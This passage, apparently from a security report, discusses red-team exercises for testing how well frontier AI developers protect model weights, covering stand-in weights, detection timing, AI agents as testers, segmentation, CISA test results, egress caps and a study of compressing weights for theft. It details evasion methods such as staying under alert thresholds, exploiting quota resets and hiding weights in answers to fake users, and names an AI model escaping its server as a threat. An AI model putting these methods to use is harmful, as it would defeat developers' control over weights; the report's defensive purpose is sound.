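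The inner controls also run on software, which has its own flaws. Segmentation relies on firewalls and login systems, and a new flaw in one of them could let a laptop user into the cluster next month. The argument is therefore weak for segmentation and much stronger for a limit built into hardware, such as the low-bandwidth cables that RAND suggests at SL4, because no software update can increase their bandwidth.

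### The case against, and some replies

An exercise that starts with the attacker already inside leaves out the warnings that break-in attempts give defenders. If an attacker sends a convincing fake email to 40 employees, and each independently has a 5 percent chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or about 87 percent. The security team might then search every laptop for the attacker's tools and watch the training cluster more closely. Testers who start with a company laptop face a team that has had no such warning.

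However, many real attacks give no such warning. A criminal may buy a stolen password, and a dishonest employee doesn't need to break in. A developer that claims to have independent security layers can't raise this objection either, because each layer is supposed to work even if the others fail.

Where the warnings lost by skipping the break-in do matter, the exercise makes the defenders look worse than they are against an outsider who has to break in. A failure by the testers is therefore stronger evidence that the defenses work against such an outsider. If the testers succeed, the developer can reasonably say that a real intruder might have set off an alarm on the way in, but it should produce some evidence that its staff report suspicious emails and that somebody acts on the reports.

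The designer can also restore some of the warnings. An employee who knows about the exercise can open the testers' malicious attachment on an ordinary laptop, so that the email filter and the detection software process the same evidence as in a real attack. The testers may also send the message to other staff. This takes a few days instead of ten weeks, and it tests whether the defenders connect a reported email with strange behavior on the network a week later.

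The other objection is that the access granted to the testers may be unrealistically narrow or broad. A newly created account usually has fewer permissions than that of an employee who has changed teams several times and kept the old permissions. It also lacks the saved passwords, old emails and half-finished scripts that a thief could use on a real employee's laptop. A test that starts from such an account can make the developer's defenses look stronger than they are. A manager in a hurry may instead give the testers broader access than any single employee has, which lets the security team dismiss a bad result as unrealistic.

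The ECB's rule for information is a good basis for answering doubts about the starting position. The firm should give testers only what an advanced attacker could have obtained with more time and without moral, ethical or legal constraints. The same rule can apply to access. The plan would explain how the attacker could plausibly have got the account, and the developer would copy a real employee's permissions and files, with that person's consent, instead of inventing a user. If anyone doubts the route, the testers can try it afterwards, as the Dutch scheme allows.

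Starting an exercise from inside is well justified when the claim being tested concerns employees or a particular inner control. The justification is much weaker when the claim is that outsiders would fail, because the developer may be relying mainly on keeping them out. To test that claim, it is worth letting the testers spend a few weeks trying to get in before they receive any help.

### What the testers should try to steal

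The testers should not take the real weights. A successful theft would put a copy on the testing firm's computers, which are probably less secure than the developer's, and nobody could be sure afterwards that the firm had deleted it completely. The ECB expects testers to explain how they secure their own infrastructure and the data they take out of a bank, but leaving a frontier model's weights in place is safer than relying on such precautions.

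Testers can instead target stand-in weights, a harmless file of realistic size stored under the same controls as the real ones. The encryption, the list of people with access, the approval rule, the monitoring and the network around the server all have to match. If the developer puts the stand-in on a spare machine because the production servers are too busy, the exercise tests that machine's defenses rather than those protecting the real weights.

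The file's contents also matter. A terabyte of zeros compresses to almost nothing, so testers could get it past an egress limit that would have stopped real weights. Random numbers avoid this problem but can't run as a model, which makes it hard to give the file any ordinary use. Already published weights from a large model are often a better choice because they compress like other weights, can be run, and do no harm if stolen.

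The stand-in file for the weights needs ordinary use to be a good test of detection. Many programs read a production model's weights every day, so the detection system has to distinguish a thief's access from legitimate ones. If nobody uses the stand-in, the first access is easy to spot, and the detection system looks better than it is. The developer can reduce this problem by having normal jobs load the file for some weeks before the exercise.

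A stand-in differs from a honeypot, although both are fake weights. RAND describes a honeypot as a fake copy placed as bait on a poorly secured server that no employee has access to, with an alarm that goes off if anyone touches it. Many of the experts RAND consulted thought honeypots were ineffective. If testers steal a honeypot without setting off the alarm, they have shown that the bait doesn't work, but they haven't beaten the controls on the real weights. The control team should therefore know where the honeypots are and keep this from the testers, who would otherwise avoid them.

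The developer also needs to place a stand-in for the weights in each environment the claim covers, including research servers and cloud partners' machines. At least one stand-in should be loaded and answering requests, because a file on a disk doesn't test whether an attacker could read the weights from the memory of a machine that is running the model.

### What counts as success

The ECB says that a TIBER-EU test has no pass or fail result because it is meant to show a firm its strengths and weaknesses. That is sensible for a bank that wants to learn, but an exercise meant as evidence for a security claim also needs a verdict, and the plan has to define in advance what counts as a pass or a fail.

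The strictest definition of a successful theft is a complete copy on a machine that the developer doesn't control. Success is easy to verify, because the testers can show that a fingerprint computed from their copy matches the original. But this definition can also produce a misleading pass. If the exercise ends while the testers have 70 percent of the file and are still copying, the defenses pass, though a real thief would have kept going.

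A looser definition of success counts the theft of a useful part of the weights. This is closer to what a thief wants, because a compressed or partial copy may still work well, but it requires a threshold for how much is useful. The designer should set that threshold before the exercise starts and lean towards a low one, because a developer has an interest in calling a stolen fraction useless afterwards.

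The loosest definition of success is proof of access, such as a screenshot, a few bytes from the file or a marker left beside it. Such proof is easy and safe to collect. It is enough to test a claim that an attacker can't reach the weights, but far from enough to test a claim that an attacker can't steal them.

If the developer relies on an alarm that needs, say, an hour of unusual traffic before it goes off, the testers have to keep copying for as long as a thief would. Moving out a small sample and calculating the rest does not test that alarm. At 100 megabytes a second, a sample of 10 gigabytes takes 100 seconds, while a full terabyte takes about two hours and 47 minutes. The calculation is correct, but it assumes that nothing would have interrupted the copying after the sample ended.

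A good report states separately whether the testers reached the file, how much of it they got out, where they started, and what help they were given. "The testers reached the file from a researcher's account and got out 3 percent of it in four weeks without setting off an alarm" is more useful to someone judging the defenses than "failed".

### Recording the time to detection

An alarm prevents a theft only if staff understand it and stop the copying before the thief has a usable copy. Suppose the copying takes ten hours. If the first alarm comes two hours after the copying starts, an analyst understands it at hour five, and the security team cuts the connection at hour eleven, the developer loses the weights despite having detected the theft eight hours before it was complete.

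The exercise should therefore record when the testers first used their access, when they reached the file, when copying began and ended, when the first alarm went off, when a person recognized an attack, and when the attack stopped. The testers can supply some of these times and the defenders the rest. Under the European Commission's rules, the testers at a bank report within four weeks of the end of active testing. The defenders, who learn of the test only when active testing is over, write their own report, and within ten weeks the two sides replay the attack together. They can then compare logs and find out whether an alarm went off that nobody read.

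These times are meaningful only if the defenders don't know about the test. According to the regulation, security staff who know about a test are likely to be more alert than usual. Secrecy is also risky, because a real attack might happen in the same weeks. The ECB therefore has testers give the control team their internet addresses, domain names and file fingerprints beforehand, as far as possible, so that the team can tell the test from a real intrusion.

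Detection should not automatically end the exercise. If it ends when the defenders catch the testers in the second week, nobody learns whether the egress limit works. The EU rules ask the control team to propose a way to continue in secret. As a last resort, testers and defenders may work together, for example by "catch-and-release", where the testers are caught and then resume. For a theft of weights, the control team should let the defenders keep responding until they have cut the testers off, and only then restore access. If it tells them too early that the attack is a drill, the exercise will not measure how fast they act after noticing it.

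### AI agents as testers

Human testers are expensive and scarce. The European Commission's rules require an outside team of at least a manager and two testers. If all three work full time for the minimum of 12 weeks, one exercise takes 36 person-weeks, not counting planning and reporting. Running a separate exercise of that length for each of the five starting positions would take 180 person-weeks, or about three and a half years of one person's time, and the defenses would have changed before the last exercise ended.

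Money alone may not solve this. The June 2026 report from Malta's financial regulator, *Comparing the TIBER-EU Framework with Other Established Non-EU TLPT Frameworks*, cites a Bank of Italy paper from the previous month that found a shortage of skilled professionals in Italy and a market concentrated among few suppliers. Firms that responded to an earlier European consultation also worried that too few testers could meet the requirements. This evidence concerns banks, but AI developers that want the elite teams RAND describes also have to look for them in a small pool.

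AI agents, meaning AI models that use software tools and carry out long tasks by themselves, can do part of the work, so much of the cost of another attempt is for computing time instead of salaries. Once a developer has built the starting position, the stand-in and the logging, it can run an agent again after each important change to the network, or twenty times from the same laptop. An agent can start each run with no memory of the route it found before, which a human team would remember.

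An agent falls between RAND's two tests at SL4, one automated and one done by a human team. The automated test is cheap and exactly repeatable, but it tries only the exits its programmers thought of. The human team can invent new routes but can't repeat its work every night. An agent can try routes that nobody programmed and still run every night, though two runs from the same start may differ. This variation makes repeated runs more valuable, because a single run would probably miss a route that the agent finds only once in twenty runs.

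To compare results over time, the developer has to keep the agent the same, so it should record the model version, instructions, tools, and time and computing budget for each run. If an agent fails in March and its successor succeeds in September, either the defenses got worse or the attacker got better, and running the March agent again then helps to tell which. The developer should also test with the new agent, since real attackers will use it.

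AI agents suit some starting positions better than others. Code on a weights server is a natural one, because one of the threats is an AI model that tries to escape the machine it runs on. An agent on an employee's laptop can search files, test passwords and look for gaps in segmentation. But it is a poor substitute for an engineer whose colleague of five years approves a request without reading it, and it can't carry a disk out of the building. If an agent fails from the engineer's account, the developer learns something about the technical controls but very little about whether the colleague would approve a bad request from the engineer.

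An AI agent may try in an hour what a careful human intruder would spread over a month, and the burst of activity is easier to notice. The plan can set a slower pace for some runs. Otherwise, the time to detection that the developer records will apply only to intruders who move quickly.

An agent with working credentials inside a frontier developer's network is itself a risk. The EU rules for bank tests include "scope and date kill switches" among their cleanup procedures. For an agent, the developer should set up these switches before the first run and enforce them from outside the machine the agent controls. The developer should let the agent reach the stand-in and the testers' receiving server but block its path to the real weights. That block must not also protect the stand-in, or the exercise will test a barrier that exists only during the exercise.

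## Testing segmentation, credentials and the interfaces to the weights

An exercise that starts from an ordinary employee's account checks whether the controls between the office network and the weights leave any way through.

### The controls between an employee and the weights

Segmentation uses firewalls and similar equipment to control which machines can connect to each other. A recruiter needs email and the hiring database but not the training cluster, so the network can block the recruiter's laptop from connecting to the cluster before anyone can enter a password. Some traffic must cross between segments so that researchers can submit jobs, administrators can install updates and monitoring tools can collect logs. Each of these exceptions is a possible route for a thief, so testers should spend much of their time on them.

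Least privilege means that each account has only the permissions its owner's work requires. RAND expects even an SL1 developer to apply the principle through a small number of roles, such as engineering or human resources. At SL2 the security team also tracks which people, devices and automated services can access what, and frequently removes unneeded permissions. This protects against an engineer who moved to another team a year ago and can still open her old project's storage. Segmentation wouldn't stop her, because her laptop is allowed through the network for legitimate reasons.

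A credential, such as a password, key file or login token, proves to a computer who is requesting access. Short-lived credentials limit the damage from a leak. A key that expires after eight hours is useless to someone who finds it in last month's backup. Expiry does little, though, against a thief who controls the engineer's laptop and can use each new key as it arrives. At SL3, RAND wants nobody to have persistent access to the weights, so people have to renew their permissions periodically.

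The number of copies also matters. At SL2, RAND accepts that researchers may have untracked copies on their own servers, but its rules still apply to those copies, and the developer must either prevent copies that break the rules or regularly search for them. At SL3, the weights are kept in a few centrally managed locations, perhaps one each for training, research and production, and researchers cannot simply make another copy. The machines that hold the weights do not also run less secure software.

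### Interfaces that let people use the weights without copying them

At SL3, RAND rules out direct read access to the weights over an ordinary network, even for authorized users, because anyone who can read a file can copy it. It suggests permitting three kinds of interface instead: one that lets researchers run any code but caps the output, a reviewed interface, and an isolated network.

A reviewed interface offers only functions that the security team has examined and certified as hard to abuse. An interface for customers could accept text and return only the model's output. Researchers who adjust a trained model need more, so RAND proposes two further functions, neither of which returns the weights. One runs data forward through the model and returns the final layer's results. The other takes the corrections calculated from those results and passes them backward through the model to train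 it.

The review is difficult because reviewers have to consider what a user could learn from many calls. RAND gives the example of code that reads one weight at a time, which looks harmless until somebody runs it for every weight. At a million calls a second, reading a model with a trillion weights would take less than 12 days. A function that scores the model's errors with a formula the engineer chooses, and returns the score, can also leak the weights.

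On an isolated network, engineers can run any code on the weights and see unlimited output, but the computers have no outside connection, their USB ports and Bluetooth are disabled, and guards or scanners keep storage devices from entering or leaving the room. RAND considers this approach promising for the most flexible research, though expensive and hard to scale. The approach assumes that people can carry out little information in their heads or on paper, which is surely right, since copying a terabyte by hand at 1,000 characters a minute would take about 1,900 years. It also assumes that guards will find every small electronic device, which is less certain, and RAND expects this to become more difficult.

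Many research teams would have to change how they work. RAND notes that popular software for debugging models and studying their internals needs full access to the weights, so it is incompatible with all three designs.

### How many people should have access

At SL3, RAND caps output-limited access at 100 people, direct access on an isolated network at 50 and the ability to make copies at 20. Some of the experts it consulted said that weights cannot be secure unless the number of authorized people drops sharply, for example to the low tens. Others thought such a cut unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified.

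With Nevo's illustrative 98 percent confidence in each employee, cutting the number with access to the weights from 100 to 20 would reduce the chance of at least one thief among them from about 87 percent to 33 percent. That is a large improvement, but a one-in-three chance is still far too high if any of the 20 could steal the weights alone.

The dispute therefore depends partly on how well the interfaces work, and RAND itself argues that more constrained interfaces can ease the conflict between security and productivity. If a dishonest researcher can use the model all day without getting a useful copy, it matters less whether there are 30 such researchers or 100. Nobody can measure the 98 percent, but an exercise can provide evidence of how well the interfaces prevent copying.

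### What to check from an employee's account

The testers' main task is to find out whether the account can reach the weights by any route. They compare what the account can connect to and open with what the developer's network plan allows. This is much quicker if they have access to the design and code, as RAND recommends, because they can look up the exceptions instead of guessing.

For each barrier, the testers should record what stopped them. A firewall may have refused the connection, the account may have lacked permission, or they may not have found a password. In the last case, the control team can supply the password as a leg-up and see whether another control stops the testers. Otherwise, they may credit segmentation for a failure that was due to bad luck.

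Testers should count the people who could get access as well as those who officially have it. Suppose 20 people are authorized to copy the weights, but another 15 administer the login system and could add themselves to the access list without anyone's approval. Then 35 people can copy the weights, and the developer has exceeded RAND's cap without knowing it.

Testers need a separate search to find untracked copies of the weights, because the developer puts stand-in weights only where it knows the real ones are. They have to look for real files, including checkpoints (snapshots saved during training), on shared drives, research servers, backups and cloud storage. A search for only very large files would miss compressed versions. When the testers find a copy, they should report where it is and leave it alone. The risk is real. RAND cites a 2023 news report that Microsoft's AI researchers had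 accidentally exposed 38 terabytes of confidential data.

Build and scheduling systems can give indirect access to the weights. A build system turns source code into the programs that run on the servers, and a scheduler assigns jobs to machines in the cluster. Both can run code on machines that hold the weights, so an employee who can change a build, or submit a job under a more privileged identity, may be able to reach the weights without permission to access them. The exercise should check who can do either, and whether submitted jobs run with the employee's permissions or the scheduler's much broader ones.

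Testing an interface to the weights usually requires a researcher's account. On a reviewed interface, testers try the approved functions in combination and look for ways around them, such as a debugging tool with an old exemption. They should ask which tools researchers used last week, since a popular tool may still provide full access that policy forbids. To test an isolated network, they need to enter the building, because a remote test can confirm that the network is unreachable but can't show whether the guards would find a memory card.

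### Five organizations that CISA tested

The best public evidence on how such controls perform comes from outside the AI industry. The US agency CISA attacks the networks of government bodies and of infrastructure operators that request a test, and publishes some of the results in detail.

In 2022, CISA spent three months testing a large infrastructure operator with a mature security program. In 2023, it simulated an attack by state hackers on a federal agency for about five months, without warning the agency's defenders. CISA's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience*, published in November 2024, describes a three-month test of another infrastructure operator. The Hacker News' *CISA Red Team Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs, One Detected Nothing* (2026) reports on the latest advisory, from August 2026, which compares simultaneous tests of a government-services organization ("Organization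 A") and a water-sector organization ("Organization B").

In all five cases, the testers took over the Windows domain, the central system that checks logins and permissions. Whoever controls it can impersonate almost any user on the network.

| Organization | Where the testers started | How far they got beyond the domain | What defenders noticed | What stopped or slowed the testers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
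| Infrastructure operator, tested in 2022 | Workstations at two sites, through phishing | Workstations connected to two sensitive systems, but neither system itself | Nothing while the testers hid; 3 of 13 deliberately noticeable actions drew a response | A second login factor at one system and lack of time at the other |
| Federal agency, tested in 2023 | An unpatched web server, then a workstation through phishing | Highly sensitive servers and a partner organization's network | Nothing in the first phase | Missing credentials between two parts of the network, until phishing opened another way in |
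| Infrastructure operator, results from 2024 | A backdoor left on a web server after earlier security testing | Several sensitive systems, including a dashboard for industrial equipment | Much of the activity on Linux machines, after CISA reported the backdoor; little on Windows | Defenders cut off most access, then agreed to stand down; testers found no path to the industrial devices' network |
| Organization A, results from 2026 | A web application with default passwords, then phishing from an internal address | Three sensitive systems and the cloud | No activity it recognized as an attack | No effective barrier reported |
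| Organization B, results from 2026 | A foothold granted by its staff, after defenders contained the phishing | Sensitive systems and the cloud | The phishing and part of the later activity | A gateway to the industrial network that blocked outbound internet traffic |

Organization B comes closest to an assumed-breach exercise. Its defenders isolated three workstations in 2, 10 and 20 minutes, according to Expert Insights' *CISA Red Team Reached Two Cloud Tenants Despite Very Different SOC Maturity* (2026). The organization would have looked very well protected if the exercise had ended there, but its staff then ran the testers' software on a machine with no special privileges. From that machine, the testers found a readable password on a management server that led to control of the domain. Although the defenders were good at stopping the break-in, the network had many of the same weaknesses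 as Organization A's.

Segmentation often failed at systems that have to connect to every part of a network. At the operator tested in 2022, CISA found firewalls between and within sites, but the rules let the servers that manage Windows machines connect to their counterparts at every other site. At one site, only the domain's login servers could connect across two subnets, so the testers went through them. They then used a device-management server to take control of the workstations next to the sensitive systems.

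In an even clearer case from the 2024 results, CISA reached a server that ran automation software and found a key there that gave access to six sensitive systems in six separate address ranges. Separating those systems gave almost no protection once the key was stolen. This is a strong reason to test an AI developer's build and scheduling systems, which have a similar role.

Old credentials repeatedly helped the testers. At the federal agency, CISA found a file of passwords left by a former employee on an open shared drive. Two of the accounts had enough privileges to access most of the network, and nobody had changed their passwords in more than eight years. The agency's identity-management system blocked common ways of reusing stolen logins, but those two accounts weren't enrolled in it. Organization A had cloud keys that never expired, and The Hacker News reports that the testers used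 such keys to reach sensitive systems.

Accounts used by software deserve particular attention because an automated job with a permanent key to the weights can be as useful to a thief as a researcher's account, and RAND's caps apply only to people. Neither organization in the 2026 tests restricted when and from where software accounts could log in to the cloud, and Expert Insights reports that CISA's red team has never seen an organization use the feature that does this. Both organizations also lacked mature procedures for cancelling stolen login tokens, so the testers could keep cloud access after defenders had removed them from other systems.

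Some controls worked. The 2022 testers couldn't crack any of the password records they took from 610 service accounts, and CISA credited the operator with strong segmentation around its most sensitive systems. Administrators of those systems worked on machines with their own firewalls. A prompt for a second login factor blocked the testers at one of the two systems.

It is less clear how much protection these barriers would have given against a real attacker. The 2022 team had workarounds in mind when its time ran out, and CISA judged that the team could have used connections employees had already opened and authenticated. At the federal agency, CISA thought that a real intruder could probably have crossed between the two parts of the network by guessing passwords for longer or by obtaining leaked ones. Once the testers had Windows credentials from their other route, they crossed undetected,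 so the network boundary had stopped them only while they lacked credentials.

The tests also showed that defenders who detect an intruder may still face a difficult decision about how to respond. In the 2024 results, defenders found the testers on the automation server. In a real attack, they would have had to shut it down, causing downtime for hundreds of systems. An AI developer might face the same choice over the scheduler for a training run that costs millions of dollars a day. The exercise should establish who has the authority to order a shutdown, including outside working hours.

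### What carries over to an AI developer

Any large organization has management systems with broad access, forgotten passwords and accounts used by software, whatever products it runs, so these weaknesses carry over best to AI developers. Much of the technical detail concerns Windows domains, which may have little to do with a training cluster, but the testers also moved through Linux servers and cloud services, which AI developers depend on.

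CISA chooses which tests to publish, so five successes out of five can't be taken as its overall success rate. But CISA says that gaining access to the login directory is not unusual in most of its engagements, so these cases are probably not outliers. Frontier AI developers may have better security than a water utility, but outsiders can't tell how much better unless the developers publish exercises in comparable detail.

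CISA's tests are much weaker evidence about the last step of a theft. The testers mostly had to show that they could reach sensitive systems, whereas someone stealing weights has to move a very large file. The targets also had nothing like RAND's reviewed interface, which is meant to protect the weights even from people who are allowed to use them. The results give good reason to doubt that segmentation alone will keep an intruder away from the weights, but they do not show whether such an interface would protect them.

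### When the wrong network, or the wrong person, is tested

A developer can test its corporate network thoroughly and learn little about the security of its training cluster. Suppose testers take over the office login system and report "full domain compromise." That term doesn't indicate how close they are to the weights. If the cluster has a separate login system, separate administrators and no trusted connection to the office, the takeover exposes employees' email but may not affect the weights. If administrators use the same accounts in both places, a thief with the same access may be close to reaching the weights.

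A clean result can mislead in the same way if the exercise leaves out a route. Testers may fail to leave the office network while a contractor logs in to the cluster directly through a cloud provider, which the exercise didn't cover. If CISA had tested only the part of the federal agency with the unpatched web server, it could have reported that its testers failed to reach the Windows network, even though the phishing email would have reached it.

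The plan should list every segment that holds weights, every login system that controls access to those segments, and every management or backup system that can reach them. A judge can then compare this list with what the testers attacked.

The other mistake is to start only from an account that segmentation is meant to stop, because a dishonest researcher may already have access to the cluster. If 150 of a company's 2,000 employees can use the cluster, a test in which the defenses stop every attack from a recruiter's laptop is evidence only about the other 1,850. That result could support Anthropic's 2025 claim about basic insiders, but not a claim to meet SL3.

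For the 150, the testers need a copy of a real researcher's permissions. Otherwise they might test only the reviewed interface and miss a debugging tool that researchers still use to read the weights directly.

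## Testing limits on outbound data

A researcher who can read the weights directly, perhaps through a forbidden debugging tool, still has to get them out. Doing so over a network means sending a very large file past equipment that can count every byte.

### Why the size of the weights helps the defender

A model with 1 trillion 16-bit parameters takes up 2 terabytes (TB). Most people who use a model want text, which takes up far less space. At six bytes a word, a researcher who takes 50,000 words of output a day receives 300 kilobytes, and copying 2 TB at that rate would take more than 18,000 years. A developer can therefore, at least in principle, let through nearly everything people want from a model and still make the model itself very slow to copy. This doesn't work for smaller secrets, such as passwords. A file of passwords is no bigger than an ordinary email attachment, so a limit low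 enough to stop it would also stop the company's email.

When Anthropic announced its ASL-3 protections in May 2025, it singled out limits on outgoing bandwidth as the control most specific to protecting model weights. Many of its other measures followed practices that security-conscious organizations already used.

### Caps and alerts

A developer can limit outgoing data with a rate cap, an alert threshold or both. A rate cap is a maximum speed that the network enforces by delaying excess data. An alert threshold is a level of traffic that triggers a warning to the security team or an automatic block, while traffic below it passes freely.

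The cap on outbound data has to be low enough for the security team to act before a useful copy is gone. Suppose a useful copy is 200 gigabytes (GB) and the team takes six hours from the first unusual traffic to cutting the connection. The cap then has to be below 200 GB in six hours, or about 9 megabytes (MB) a second. With a cap of 100 MB a second, the thief could finish in 33 minutes, more than five hours before the team cut the connection.

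A thief can also evade alert thresholds by staying just below them. If the alarm goes off at 1 MB a second, a thief who sends 0.9 MB a second gets 200 GB out in just over two and a half days. Measuring the total over a longer period helps, since a second alarm at 10 GB a day would catch the same thief after about three hours.

At SL3, RAND calls for automatic detection of jumps in traffic, long connections and a rising number of connections. It also calls for tracking total queries to the model, both for each user and for all users together, since a thief might spread the work over many short sessions or fake accounts. SL4 is stricter and requires all communications to fit one of a small set of well-understood uses, with an alert for anything else.

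### What Anthropic has said about its limits

In May 2025, Anthropic called its egress controls "preliminary". Its systems could block suspicious traffic when unusual bandwidth use suggested a theft. The company expected its limits to become low enough "over time" to make it very difficult to steal the weights before detection, even for an attacker who had otherwise significantly compromised its systems. This implies that the limits weren't that low yet. Anthropic also reported that setting them had the side benefit of forcing it to find out how data was leaving its internal systems.

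By February 2026, Anthropic had dropped the word "preliminary". Its Risk Report that month listed egress bandwidth controls first among ten notable security controls and described them as making large-scale theft of "multi-terabyte model weights more time-consuming and detectable", a more modest claim than "very difficult". The controls were still on the list in August, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the next report. Anthropic had redacted caveats on six of the ten controls without identifying which six, so readers can't tell whether the egress limits have one.

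Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 31, 2026) reports that the company set its computing clusters to block all outbound traffic by default, as part of a company-wide security effort that began in April. An exercise at a company with such a rule should concentrate on the exceptions, because each one is an outbound route that someone chose to allow.

Neither the May 2025 announcement nor the February list gives a rate in bytes per second, so outsiders can't calculate how long a theft from Anthropic would take. They can do that calculation with RAND's published example figures.

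### RAND's figures for a two-terabyte model

In RAND's example of the output-limited interface for SL3, one connection takes in researchers' code and data, and another returns results at no more than 400 KB an hour. The total output should stay below a small share of the weights, such as 1 percent a year. RAND also suggests giving each approved researcher a quota of 1 GB a month, with a hard limit on the number of accounts with quotas, for example 50.

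The hourly figure comes to about 111 bytes a second, or nearly 900 bits. RAND gives the rate as about 100 bits a second, apparently confusing bits with bytes. Reading the number as bits rather than bytes changes it by a factor of eight, which matters to anyone who copies it into a network configuration.

A thief also doesn't need all 2 TB. RAND points out that models work decently with 4 bits per weight, which reduces the file to 500 GB. Many large models are also mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parts for any given word, and a quarter of the weights might be enough to provide dangerous capabilities. That would leave 125 GB. RAND therefore advises developers to assume that a useful copy is at least ten times smaller than the stored model, which is 200 GB for the 2 TB model, and preferably smaller still.

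At 1 GB a month per account, taking 200 GB would require nearly 17 years with one account and four months with 50. No researcher has 50 accounts, but someone who controls the login system might be able to use all of them. CISA's testers took over the central login system in all five organizations described earlier.

The account quotas are also much looser than the other figures in the example. Fifty accounts at 1 GB a month add up to 600 GB a year, which is 30 percent of the 2 TB model and thirty times the suggested 1 percent. The hourly cap of 400 KB allows only about 3.5 GB a year. A developer that uses the quotas without the overall limit is relying on the weakest part of the design.

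Quotas can also fail around their reset date. If they renew on the first of each month and no hourly limit applies, a thief with 50 accounts can take 50 GB on January 31, 50 GB in February, 50 GB in March and 50 GB on April 1. The thief would then have all 200 GB in two months instead of four. A quota that counts data sent over the previous 30 days doesn't have this flaw, and testers can find out in an afternoon which kind the developer uses.

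For SL4, RAND replaces these limits on particular interfaces with a hardware-enforced limit on every continuous connection out of the protected environment. Its example is 5 percent of the size of the weights per year, though it says setting the threshold accurately needs more research. For the 2 TB model, that is 100 GB a year, or about 3 KB a second. At that rate, a copy reduced to 200 GB would take two years to send out. If the developer calculated the 5 percent from the reduced size, only 10 GB a year could leave, and the same copy would take 20 years. The plan should state which size the developer used.

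At SL5, RAND allows up to 50 GB a month to leave a completely isolated network. This is six times the SL4 allowance for a 2 TB model, but the data leaves on storage devices rather than over an open connection. Each device may hold at most a hundredth of the weights. Transfers should be rare, and several people have to review and approve each one.

All these limits depend on dangerous models being large. RAND warns that the approach may become untenable if much smaller models gain capabilities that are dangerous to spread. A model with 20 billion parameters at 4 bits each takes up 10 GB, which 50 accounts could remove in six days.

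### How far a thief could shrink the file

In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) tested whether a thief could exceed RAND's tenfold reduction. Companies already compress models to run them more cheaply, but those versions have to work immediately and run fast. A thief can accept a damaged copy and repair it later on other computers.

The method splits the weights into small groups and replaces each group with a reference to the closest match in a list of typical groups. It then compresses the remaining errors in the same way, up to four times. After the theft, further training repairs much of the damage from compression.

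The main test used Qwen2-1.5B, a small open model with 1.5 billion parameters. Brown and colleagues allowed 1 billion tokens (fragments of words) for the repair, about 0.014 percent of the 7 trillion in the model's original training data. They then tested the repaired model on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test on which guessing scores about 25 percent. The original model scored 56.5 percent. A copy compressed to 1.15 bits per parameter scored 54.9 percent and one compressed to 0.58 bits scored 48.4 percent, while a leading method designed for running models efficiently did no better than guessing at either size. A network with random starting weights given the same repair training scored 25.6 percent, so the knowledge had come from the compressed weights.

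The 1.15-bit copy is compressed about fourteenfold (16 divided by 1.15), not sixteenfold as the paper says. A larger model, Qwen2-7B, fared worse, falling from 70.5 to 48.5 when compressed roughly tenfold, to about 1.5 bits, although it received only a twentieth as much repair training. At 3 bits it scored 65.5, about the same as with the standard method.

The most alarming figure, a 160-fold reduction of Llama-3-70B to 0.1 bits per parameter, has much weaker support. Brown and colleagues measured only how closely the compressed numbers matched the originals and did not fully test the model's remaining abilities. By the same measure, larger models seemed easier to compress, so a frontier model might shrink further than the small ones did. Brown and colleagues also claim up to 100-fold compression "with minimal trade-offs" in their abstract, but the copies they gave the knowledge test were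 compressed much less.

The table applies these ratios to the 2 TB model.

| Copy | Size | One account, 1 GB a month | 50 accounts | Cap of 100 GB a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete, 16 bits | 2,000 GB | 167 years | 40 months | 20 years |
| RAND's tenfold reduction | 200 GB | 17 years | 4 months | 2 years |
| 1.15 bits, little loss in a small model | 144 GB | 12 years | 3 months | 17 months |
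| 0.58 bits, clear loss in a small model | 73 GB | 6 years | 6 weeks | 9 months |
| 0.1 bits, usefulness not established | 12.5 GB | 1 year | 8 days | 6 to 7 weeks |

If the 0.1-bit copy worked, a cap that seems to delay theft of the weights by two years would delay it by less than two months. RAND was right to ask for a reduction of more than tenfold, and a developer should also recalculate its limits whenever compression improves.

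### Theft through ordinary answers

Brown and colleagues also estimated how long a theft would take from a server that answers the public. In their scenario, the thief controls the server and hides pieces of the weights in answers to fake customers, because the developer inspects outgoing traffic and would notice anything that didn't look like an answer. The time in days is

T = (M × c) / (E × N × s)

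where M is the size of the model in bits, c is the fraction left after compression, E is the number of bits sent to each user per day, N is the number of fake users, and s is the share of each answer that can carry hidden data. If the developer has a fixed chance p of detecting the thief on any day, the theft succeeds with probability (1 − p)ᵀ.

The paper estimates how long it would take to steal a model with 1.8 trillion 16-bit parameters, with and without 32-fold compression. It assumes at most 200,000 fake users, hidden data making up at most one-tenth of the text they receive, and a 0.1 percent chance of detection per day. At the upper estimates, if each user receives ten pages of text a day, stealing the uncompressed model takes 6,000 days and succeeds about 0.25 percent of the time. Compression shortens the theft to 188 days and raises the success rate to 83 percent.

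The kind of output matters even more than compression. If each user generates one image per day, the data leaving the server increases about fiftyfold, and the time needed to steal the compressed weights falls to less than four days. Brown and colleagues suggest keeping the language model on separate machines from those that produce images or speech. The language model's machines could then have a low-bandwidth outbound connection, even if customers receive large files.

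The 83 percent success rate depends heavily on the assumed chance of detection. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that they did not account for detection becoming more likely as activity increases. If using 200,000 fake accounts raised the daily chance of detection to 1 percent, the same 188-day theft would succeed only about 15 percent of the time. The thief also has to compress the weights on the compromised server, and the developer might notice the computing power this uses.

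### Making the weights harder to steal

Brown and colleagues tested three ways of changing the weights. One was to train a model so that its weights were less alike and therefore harder to compress. This made compression only 3 to 10 percent harder. If the training made the 144 GB copy 10 percent larger, 50 accounts would need about nine more days to remove it.

Another defense, which Buck Shlegeris proposed in 2023, keeps changing how the weights are arranged without changing what the model does, so that pieces taken at different times don't fit together. The researchers found a mathematical way to undo much of the rearrangement. They made a single recovered layer useful again with little computation, but rebuilding the whole model appeared to be much harder. The defense may therefore slow a thief down, but it is too early to rely on it.

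The researchers preferred a watermark, a hidden mark in the weights that records where and when a copy was used. Adding it to one layer took a tenth of a second, and they could still read it after training the model on a further 1.2 million tokens. They did not test deliberate removal, and a thief who compresses the weights and then trains on a billion tokens would alter them far more than this training did. A watermark can't prevent a theft, but it may help the developer find out which server the copy came from. An exercise could check this by giving each stand-in a different mark.

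Brown and colleagues call strict upload limits one of the most straightforward and effective preventive defenses. They cite a 2024 proposal by Ryan Greenblatt to limit a server's outgoing data to what its customers need, and to compress its answers to reduce that amount.

### What the exercise has to measure

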